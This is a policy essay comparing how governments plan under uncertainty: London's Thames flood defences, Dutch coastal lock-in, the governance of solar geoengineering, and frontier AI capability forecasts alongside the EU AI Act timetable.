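The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners in 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years of monitoring, reports that the estuary's tidal defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

The Thames Barrier, the best known of these defences, is a row of steel gates across the river in east London that began operating in 1982. It protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The Agency closes the Barrier when a storm tide is coming, so the walls upstream only need to hold back ordinary high tides, while those downstream have to hold back storm tides by themselves.

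As the sea rises, the Barrier will have to close more often to protect the upstream walls from ordinary tides. The Agency wants to keep the average below 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Raising the upstream walls reduces closures by letting higher tides pass safely.

#### The futures and the options

The original planners treated about 90 centimetres as a likely sea-level rise by 2100 and tested their options against an extreme case in which the highest storm tides rose by 2.7 metres. For the ten-year review, the Agency adopted the highest of the British government's 2018 projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. It also planned to test other scenarios.

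The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century:

- upgrade the present Barrier, either by itself or with four marshes set aside to store floodwater (two options)
- build a new barrier with one set of gates, at either Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, both downstream (two options)
- build a barrier with two sets of gates and locks for ships, at either of those sites or by converting the present one (three options)

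The first four options have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. The barriers with two sets of gates cost more, and present projections do not justify them. But the Agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first, because by then the gates may have to close on almost every high tide. Much later, it may have to replace the barrier with one that stays closed permanently.

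#### What the Agency monitors

The Agency tracks ten indicators and reviews them every five years. It uses sea level, extreme water levels and river flows in its flood models and to work out how high the walls need to be. The condition of the defences and the operation of the Barrier show whether the plan is working. The number of people and buildings affects how much protection each area should get. The other indicators are erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk.

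The Environment Agency updates the whole plan every ten years, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. When projections change, it normally moves the deadlines but keeps the planned heights. An engineer can therefore design a wall without knowing exactly when London will need it. If the projections changed enough, the Agency could switch to a different option.

#### What the ten-year review changed

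The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the results of the first full review.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Planning time for downstream walls | 5 years | 10–15 years |
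| Favoured options for the Barrier | Two | All remain open |

The upstream deadline moved because the Agency adopted a higher projection and corrected its estimate of today's high tides. The projection for the downstream walls also rose, but the earlier estimate of today's storm tides had been too high. The monitoring review suggested that the downstream deadline might be later, but the Agency kept it at 2040.

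The decision on the Barrier moved because officials learned that their own procedures would take longer, not because of the rising sea. London still needs the new option by 2070, but the Agency now allows 30 years to plan, approve and build it, up from 20 in the original plan. Because the downstream walls need more planning time, work on them has to start between 2025 and 2030.

The Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026 and will reassess all the options for the Barrier by 2030.

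To keep every option open until 2040, the Agency needs rights to land for each one. It has marked out areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. The number of homes in the plan area grew by 17 per cent in the decade after 2009. Each new estate makes it harder to keep a site free and increases the damage a flood would do.

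### The Dutch Delta Programme

Dykes, dunes and dams protect more than half of the Netherlands, including 62 per cent of its urban area. A flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there, and the government responded with the Delta Works, a series of dams, dykes and storm barriers that engineers finished in 1997. In 2007 the government set up a second commission to prepare for climate change, although no disaster had prompted it. The commission led to the Delta Programme, in which the national government, provinces, municipalities and elected water boards plan together.

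Three arrangements are meant to keep the programme going when governments change:

- An independent delta commissioner leads the work and each year proposes a programme to the cabinet, which sends it to parliament on budget day with its response.
- The Delta Fund pays for defences outside the annual budget negotiations.
- The partners review the main decisions every six years.

The commissioner is a public watchdog of the kind LaPorte and Keller wanted, and the fund protects long projects from the yearly votes that stopped work at Yucca Mountain. But the commissioner can only advise, and later cabinets still decide how much to put into the fund.

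Dutch engineers can also describe tipping points for particular structures. At several places, the country drains river water into the sea by opening gates at low tide, which gets harder as the sea rises. At IJmuiden, near Amsterdam, the engineers expect to depend entirely on pumps once the sea rises about 40 centimetres. On the Afsluitdijk, the long dam across the north of the country, they expect this after a rise of between 80 centimetres and 1 metre.

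The first six-yearly review, in 2020 and 2021, changed little. The second, in September 2026, concluded that the present course could not continue, according to Deltaprogramma (2026), the programme's official website. The commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP, or €11 billion a year, to at least 2 per cent. Dutch News' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that he also wants to start preparing now to replace the Maeslantkering, the storm barrier near Rotterdam. He said people will have to use land differently in the most vulnerable areas.

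Verdaas raised these problems before the review. In 2024 he warned that improving the present approach would not be enough, according to Deltaprogramma (2024). He also advised studying how to finance the work in the long term, according to a cabinet letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The new programme includes an agenda for preparing decisions that the government cannot or need not take yet, such as how to respond to an extreme rise in sea level.

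### Lock-in in Dutch coastal policy

Before the 2026 review, De Botselier, Groen and colleagues asked why a programme designed to adapt had changed so little (*Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms*, 2025). Dutch scientists projected that the sea could rise 1.2 metres by 2100 if emissions were high, and more than 2 metres if Antarctic ice melted faster. Existing policy allowed for at most 1 metre. It also relied almost entirely on holding the present coastline, and had no plans to move people inland, build defences further out to sea or make low-lying areas better able to withstand floods.

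De Botselier and colleagues read the 2011 to 2024 editions of the programme's annual report, related government decisions and earlier research. Between December 2020 and August 2021, they held 10 interviews with 13 experts, mostly officials. They sorted the answers using a list of lock-in mechanisms from earlier studies and looked for new ones. To test possible causes, they then worked back from an outcome through the decisions that led to it, a method called process tracing.

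They found six mechanisms that reinforced the existing policy:

| Mechanism | How it works | Dutch example |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Doing more of the same lowers the unit cost | Adding sand to beaches costs less per unit in larger volumes |
| Economies of scope | Familiar methods spread to similar projects | The Sand Engine, a huge artificial sandbank that currents spread along the coast |
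| Learning effects | Experience makes familiar methods seem more reliable | Officials trust the national water agency's skill with sand and storm barriers |
| Habituation | People grow attached to what they know | Parties praised the Delta Works in their 2023 election programmes |
| Adaptive expectations | People invest because they expect protection to continue | The government planned two nuclear power plants in flood-prone Zeeland |
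| Complexity and opacity of politics | Politicians favour results that come soon | The Delta Fund pays almost only for meeting the flood standards set for 2050 |

The fund's narrow purpose was a compromise. An interviewee closely involved in creating it said officials knew a broader fund would suit the long-term problem better. Money was short during the financial crisis, so they accepted guaranteed money for fewer things. This protected dyke-building from later governments but left little for preparing alternatives.

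De Botselier and colleagues also identified two barriers that do not reinforce themselves. People weigh the immediate loss of land against a benefit they may never see, and no level of government takes full responsibility for long-term planning. The national government closed its spatial planning ministry in 2010 and left most decisions about land to provinces and municipalities, which often lack the money and staff. They found no evidence that powerful companies were keeping the policy in place. Dredging firms, for example, were also helping to develop alternatives.

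The study is better at showing how lock-in could work than how much each mechanism mattered. It covers one country, and most interviewees were looking back on decisions made by their own organisations. Some findings depend on a single interview.

A policy can also stay unchanged without being locked in. A planner using adaptive pathways would also keep adding sand, which is cheap and easy to stop, until sea level neared a tipping point. The Dutch government's research programme reported in 2023 that the present approach could technically cope with a rise of at least 3 metres. The study's strongest evidence therefore concerns choices that close off alternatives, such as putting nuclear plants on low ground.

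The 2026 review partly supports both sides. The commissioner accepted much of the criticism, which suggests that the review cycle can correct a policy. But Deltaprogramma (2026), a summary of the new programme, still lists strengthening dykes and adding sand among the main measures. It also calls for reserving space along all major waters for future dykes, which keeps options open only if municipalities prevent building there.

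De Botselier and colleagues point to an earlier Dutch programme, Room for the River, as a more flexible model. After floods in 1993 and 1995, the government gave rivers more space and let local authorities propose alternatives to its projects, provided the alternatives reduced risk by the same amount. Few of these proposals succeeded, but the arrangement helped win local support.

### Why floods are a favourable case

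Flood planners have advantages that many other regulators lack. They can measure sea level to within millimetres and have more than a century of records. The sea rises slowly enough for a government to spend years on a decision, and engineers can raise a wall by 50 centimetres now and more later. London's walls also protect it whatever other cities do, so it doesn't face the coordination problem that makes cutting emissions difficult.

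Responsibility is clearer than in climate talks, but it is still divided. The Environment Agency wrote the Thames plan but maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39 per cent by length. Other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets the Agency repair a neglected wall and recover the cost from its owner, but further down the estuary it has no express power to force owners to do the work.

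Even a measurable signal can be hard to interpret. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, mostly to make room for river floodwater. That equals the Agency's limit for an average year. But the Barrier has closed more than ten times in only two other years, and by 2020 the Agency had found no statistically significant upward trend. Acting on that one year would have been a mistake, but waiting for a clear trend uses up some of the 30 years needed to replace the Barrier.

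The Agency plans to stop using the Barrier against smaller river floods by 2035, which will reduce closures. It accepts that this will increase the risk to parts of west London and has promised to work with residents on other protection.

#### Triggers that come too late

The sea could also start rising faster after planners have based a decision on the measurements. At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, it rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. If the faster rate continued, the sea would rise by about 40 centimetres between 1990 and 2100. To reach the Agency's 1.15 metres, it would have to rise by an average of almost 13 millimetres a year after 2018.

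A planner who relied on the gauge alone could therefore approve a wall that was much too low. The Agency avoids this by setting its deadlines from a high projection and checking it against measurements. This is sensible, but the plan still depends on forecasts. If Antarctic ice melted much faster than that projection assumes, London could need a new barrier before 2070, and the Agency would have less than the 30 years it now allows.

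#### Triggers that governments ignore

A trigger also has no effect if nobody has to act on it. Three water board policy officers told De Botselier and colleagues that elected officials sometimes fear being accused of scaremongering if they stress the need to prepare for extreme sea-level rise. Promising stronger dykes is easier. The Union of Water Boards reviewed the programmes of the eight largest Dutch parties in the 2023 election and found that all the main parties supported the present approach.

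Such broad support gives Dutch flood policy the constancy that American nuclear waste policy lacked, but it can also make the policy harder to change. LaPorte and Keller's conditions for constancy include detecting and correcting failures early, which is difficult when voters and officials are proud of the policy.

London's plan has so far required new dates, maintenance and preparations, which are easier to agree on than a new barrier. By 2040 the Agency must choose a site for the barrier and give up the others. The government will then have to start paying for a barrier that may not protect anyone for another 30 years.

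## Solar geoengineering: rules for a technology not yet in use

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, is a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. Unlike a flood barrier, which protects a city without affecting other countries' weather, it would change the weather everywhere. Nobody has tried it on a scale that would affect the climate, so governments still have time to make rules before anyone depends on it.

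### How stratospheric aerosol injection would work

Researchers have focused on a method called stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spray fine particles, or a gas that forms them, about 18 to 20 kilometres above the ground. Winds would spread the particles around the world, and most would stay up for about a year because they would be far above the rain clouds. Reflecting roughly 1 per cent of incoming sunlight might cool the world by about 1°C.

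The idea of cooling the planet by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere comes from volcanoes. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of the gas there in 1991, and the world cooled by around half a degree over the following year. Computer models consistently show that spraying could start to lower average temperatures within months (Lazard, *Planetary Power*, 2026).

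Carbon dioxide would continue to build up in the air and make the oceans more acidic. The cooling would also be uneven. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that models which held temperatures steady while carbon dioxide rose showed less rain worldwide. Another set of simulations showed a possible patch of warming over the North Atlantic. Lazard notes that models disagree on whether rainfall would increase or decrease in some regions. Better models could settle part of that disagreement, but natural swings in the weather would still limit predictions of a particular country's rain. Sulphur particles would also damage the ozone layer.

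#### Why a sudden stop is dangerous

Aircraft would need to replace the particles constantly. If they stopped after the particles had offset 1°C of warming for decades, the particles would fall out within a year or two, and much of that warming would return within about ten more years. The world would warm perhaps three times as fast as it does now, leaving farmers and wildlife little time to adjust. Researchers call this termination shock.

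The danger of stopping suddenly depends on how much warming the particles hide. Abruptly ending a programme that hid only 0.2°C would add less warming than the world now experiences in a decade. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in "The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering" (2018) that even a large programme could be fairly safe if several countries kept spare aircraft, because they would have some months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much. A government that wanted to stop for good could reduce the spraying gradually.

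That argument holds only if somebody remains able and willing to fly the aircraft. Ending a programme that masked 1°C of warming, without letting that warming return, would require removing roughly 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or about fifty years of emissions at the present rate. The operators would have to keep the programme running until that removal was complete, whereas nuclear waste managers can eventually seal a repository and leave.

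### Free driving

Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost about $3.5 billion to develop and an average of $2.25 billion a year for its first 15 years. Smith later put the cost of larger programmes at around $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, which many governments could pay on their own.

When any one country can cheaply cool the world, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem. In an invented example, three countries want different amounts of cooling, and each loses $100 billion a year multiplied by the square of the gap, in degrees, between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets.

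| Cooling of the world | Loss to A (wants 0.2°C) | Loss to B (wants 0.4°C) | Loss to C (wants 1.5°C) | Total loss, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | 225 | 245 |
| 0.4°C | 4 | 0 | 121 | 125 |
| 0.7°C | 25 | 9 | 64 | 98 |
| 1.5°C | 169 | 121 | 0 | 290 |

The three countries together would do best with 0.7°C of cooling. But C gains by continuing to 1.5°C, and the other two cannot offset this by spraying less, because they are not spraying. They end up much worse off, and the total loss is greater than if nobody had invented the technology. Even if C had to pay $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, it would cool the world by about 1.4°C.

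Free riding led each country in the earlier emissions example to do too little, because the others received most of the benefit of its cuts. Here C does too much, because it receives all the benefit of the extra cooling and the others suffer the harm. A geoengineering treaty therefore has to restrain an eager country, unlike an emissions treaty, which has to persuade reluctant ones to act.

Weitzman proposed letting countries vote on the level of cooling, and requiring a larger majority if too much cooling would do more harm than too little. In the example, a simple majority would stop at 0.4°C, for a total loss of $125 billion, but the vote would help only if country C obeyed it.

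Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory game ("Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty", 2020). Players who preferred different temperatures spent money to change a shared one, and those who wanted the most cooling lowered it below the level that was best for the group. In some versions the others could pay to undo the cooling, which made the outcome worse because players wasted money working against each other.

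Unlike real governments, though, the players had no armies or trade sanctions. Erin Sikorsky, a former US intelligence official, told E&E News that the United States and China could stop anyone else from deploying the technology (Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). A Harvard researcher has concluded that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the global temperature (Salata Institute (2026), *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*). A programme would need a fleet of special aircraft flying in plain view for decades, so a small state or a billionaire acting in secret is unlikely to become a free driver. These objections apply much less to a great power, since nobody could easily stop the United States or China.

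### Attempts at control

#### Experiments and public research

Harvard researchers began planning the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) in 2015. They wanted to release a kilogram or two of chalk-like particles from a balloon and measure how the particles spread and reflected light. In 2021 they planned a flight over northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. Indigenous Sámi leaders and environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

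The amount of material SCoPEx would have released posed no serious danger, and many opponents were more concerned about where the work would lead and who had agreed to it. Their success did not prevent other releases. Make Sunsets, a small American company, had begun launching balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and later moved to the United States. According to Poulin, it told the Environmental Protection Agency in 2025 that it had released about 0.1 tons, far more than SCoPEx would have used. The company sells "cooling credits" to pay for the flights.

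Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative science, is spending £56.8 million to find out whether any cooling method could be workable, safe and governable. Most of the projects use models, laboratories or observations of volcanoes. ARIA also pays for a few small outdoor experiments on questions that researchers cannot answer with models.

#### Stardust

Two former Israeli government physicists and a colleague founded Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, in 2023. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company has hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek regulation and possible federal contracts. For years it required scientists who studied its particles to sign nondisclosure agreements. In May 2026 it revealed that the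 particles are spheres of amorphous silica half a micron across, and it is seeking patents on them. Its 2023 presentation to investors described full deployment by 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though the company says this no longer reflects its thinking.

In late 2025, Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, planned "outdoor contained experiments" from April 2026, according to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*. An aircraft would draw in stratospheric air and mix it with sun-reflecting particles on board. According to SRM360's public tracker, *Outdoor Experiments*, the company now has no plans for outdoor tests. The tracker also lists earlier trials that used materials such as air-show smoke. Stardust describes those trials as equipment checks.

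Stardust published its own 14-page guidelines in April 2026, when there were few official rules (Hiar (2026), *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). Yedvab told DW, the German broadcaster, that governments would make any decision on deployment. Shuchi Talati, who runs the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, objected that a company cannot define safety by its own standards and then certify that it has met them. She is right about the conflict of interest, because Stardust's investors get their money back only if governments buy from it. Her group is working with scientific and environmental organisations on independent standards, but these will be voluntary unless a government adopts them.

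#### State bans and United Nations talks

In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made such releases a felony with fines of up to $100,000. Some supporters of these bills were responding to the false belief that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. A state can prevent a launch from its own territory, but particles released near the equator would still drift over Florida.

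Governments have made even less progress internationally. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention made a non-binding agreement that geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should wait for an adequate scientific basis, with an exception for small studies. The United States is not a party to the convention. At the UN Environment Assembly, Switzerland led proposals for an international assessment in 2019 and a group of experts in 2024, but governments adopted neither. Mulugetta and co-authors credit African leaders with helping to defeat a resolution that called for more research. Hassan and Thompson (2025) report in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* that no government proposed a resolution on the subject at the next assembly, in December 2025.

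ARIA funded three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating rules for aerosol injection. They failed to agree each time. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that players representing states exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and that the scientists were often overlooked. Three role-plays can't show that real talks would fail, especially since the organisers built today's rivalries into them. But the dispute over where research ends and deployment begins would probably arise in any negotiation.

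Interest has grown because governments now expect warming to pass 1.5°C. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026. Talati and a colleague left with mixed feelings, and in DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* they describe pressure from some people in the field to move faster with fewer constraints. As of early December, no treaty specifically governed solar geoengineering, and no government had announced a plan to deploy it.

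### Non-use or governed research

In 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Governments that joined would not fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on the technology or deploy it, and would oppose its inclusion in international climate policy. Hundreds of researchers have signed the proposal.

Some leading supporters of non-use set out the legal case for it in November 2026. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises their argument that precaution normally means restraining an activity until evidence shows its risks are acceptable. They say no safe experiment can supply that evidence for solar geoengineering, because only full deployment would reveal its effects on the climate and ecosystems. They would still permit ordinary atmospheric research.

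Supporters of governed research oppose deployment for now but want public, supervised studies to continue. A UN Environment Programme working paper took roughly this position in May 2026, concluding that the technology was not viable at present but that continued research under global oversight was prudent.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest about what a small experiment can discover. A balloon flight can show whether particles clump together or react with ozone, but not what decades of spraying would do to the Indian monsoon. Modellers need these particle measurements, and Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* warns that relying too heavily on models can create false confidence. Whether the smaller discoveries are worth having depends on what other effects the research has.

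#### Does research create momentum?

Research gives people careers, equipment and reasons to want more funding. Hassan and Thompson, who favour governed research, accept that research is not neutral. After some advocates of research expressed dismay at Stardust's $60 million funding round in 2025, Bruggink, Low and colleagues asked in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why those advocates were surprised.

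Research on solar geoengineering doesn't lead inevitably to its use. Modelling groups have compared simulations since 2011 and published 170 papers without producing a deployment programme. Opponents stopped SCoPEx, and the city council of Alameda, California, halted a University of Washington cloud-brightening experiment in 2024. But these cases are weak evidence of what happens once a company owns patents and aircraft and has a government contract. The worry that research builds momentum towards use is therefore a better argument against private development than against publicly funded modelling, and a government could ban patents and sales while continuing to pay for models.

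#### Does it weaken emission cuts?

Critics also fear that people will make less effort to cut emissions if they think a cheap remedy is available. Christine Merk and colleagues tested this in "Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts" (2016) by giving more than 650 Germans a chance to buy carbon offsets. Those who had first learned about aerosol injection bought more offsets than those who had not. Todd Cherry and colleagues reported in 2021 that telling Americans about solar geoengineering did not reduce their support for a carbon tax, and may have increased it. Perhaps hearing about the technology made the climate problem seem more serious.

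Talbot Andrews and colleagues studied a game in which one player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering and the others, the citizens, paid to prevent a disaster ("Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game", 2022). Citizens continued to pay when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided using it even though everyone would have done better with it.

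A 2017 study of a related technology, removing carbon dioxide from the air, found that Americans who read about it saw climate change as less of a threat, which reduced their support for cutting emissions.

These experiments mostly measure how the public reacts soon after hearing of an idea. They can't show what an oil company's lobbyists or a finance ministry would do once a programme was working. A ministry that compared costs and benefits would have a defensible reason to cut emissions less. If damage rises with the square of warming, limiting warming to 1.8°C instead of 2.8°C reduces the damage from an additional tonne of carbon dioxide by more than a third, leaving aside ocean acidification and the risk of a sudden stop. The public seems less easily distracted from cutting emissions than critics feared. The greater danger is that governments will be distracted, and nobody has found a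 good way to test that.

#### Is ignorance safer?

The volcanic evidence is public and engineers have already published designs for the aircraft, so a country that stopped its research would do little to prevent misuse. It would mainly give up the ability to judge other people's claims. Hassan and Thompson heard this concern from campaigners and young people at the UN assembly, several of whom thought that refusing to discuss the subject would leave decisions to more powerful countries. Some of them also wanted a ban. Hassan and Thompson's organisation works to widen such discussions, so the people they heard from may not be typical.

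Trish Lavery led work on four fictional scenarios set in 2036 for the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026). In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check the accusation. Lavery told ARIA that even a country that never wants geoengineering "might want to know what it means if it's done to you".

This is a strong reason to pay for monitoring and modelling, but a weaker one to develop better particles. Non-use advocates could accept much of the monitoring and modelling, since they would not restrict atmospheric research. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), written with one of Stardust's founders, tries to connect particle development to monitoring by arguing that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools any decision would need.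 A government could test that claim without buying a cooling programme, but it should not rely on the manufacturer to test it.

### How well the timing limit fits

Collingridge's dilemma describes well the lack of knowledge about solar geoengineering's effects. Officials in 1920 could have learned something about cars from the first cities that filled up with them, but no country can test cooling the planet without affecting every other country. By the time the effects of a full programme on rainfall were known, stopping it suddenly might be more dangerous than continuing.

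The Collingridge dilemma is a poorer guide to how easily governments can make rules early. Solar geoengineering has no established industry and no voters who depend on it, yet countries could not even agree to set up a group of experts. They also know more than Collingridge's account would suggest, because researchers have already explained how termination shock would make a programme hard to end. The stalled talks are mainly a failure of coordination, since no authority can make a powerful country accept a limit on cooling.

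Governments could impose some rules without a treaty. Stardust is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters near Tel Aviv, so the American and Israeli governments could require it to publish its test results and get a licence before any outdoor release. That would be much easier now than after either government had become its customer.

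## How governments have handled frontier AI

Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering, but hundreds of millions of people already use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of these are large language models from American companies, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company trains a model on enormous amounts of text, then trains it further on tasks such as writing software. Engineers don't choose all of the model's abilities, and they discover many of them by testing it afterwards.

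The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* sorts AI risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions such as loss of human control, and wider harm to society such as mass unemployment. Experts disagree about how likely the worst of these are. A law on frontier AI also has to cover models that don't yet exist when legislators vote on it.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Todd himself, AI researchers, the public and "superforecasters" (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events).

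| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
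| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Solution by AI of a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

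Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as a small step, though on a steady exponential trend it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. People who forecast solar power made a similar mistake.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and then far surpassing humans within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI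 would have little effect on total employment and output by now.

Todd's list is also not a random sample, because it leans towards technical tests and he chose what to revisit. But the errors were large enough to matter to a government. In early 2025, officials had no agreed way to choose between the superforecasters' predictions and those in *AI 2027*. An official who trusted the superforecasters would have prepared too slowly, while one who trusted *AI 2027* would have expected too much too soon.

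### Measuring what the models can do

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones a model completes. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds four times in five only on tasks of up to about 7 hours.

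In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizons of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The doubling time matters greatly to anyone writing a rule that will apply in two years. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow in two years to about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. At the recent rate, it would grow to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year.

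The measurements have also become less precise. Long tasks are scarce, and METR has often had to guess how long a person would need for them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected one forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A model released soon afterwards scored about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66, and by early March she thought her prediction was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though METR had since changed the tasks.

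Outside analysts have checked the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present rate of doubling, that is only about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples do not mean equal progress, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

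A larger dispute concerns which tasks to count. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR found a similar weakness on work that a computer can't mark. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

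Both kinds of measurement can be accurate, and they matter to different regulators. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, so an agency worried about cyberattacks should pay close attention to METR's main trend. A labour ministry should care more about ordinary office work, where the models have advanced more slowly.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most comprehensive law on AI, and its timetable shows how hard it is to legislate while the technology is changing. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with stricter rules for riskier uses. A high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, would have to meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

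| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach agreement |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties |
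| December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The two delays came from an amending law called the AI Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The official reason was that Europe's standards committee had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show that they comply. A company that follows the published standards will be presumed to meet the law, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

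EU politicians changed the AI Act partly to protect Europe's competitiveness. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. On this view, the changes gave the EU more time but did not fix the law.

The EU's late standards are mainly a failure of capacity, since it had decided what it wanted but had not finished the detailed work needed to apply it. The delay did not affect the rules for frontier models, because the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their original date (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Omnibus also added two new bans.

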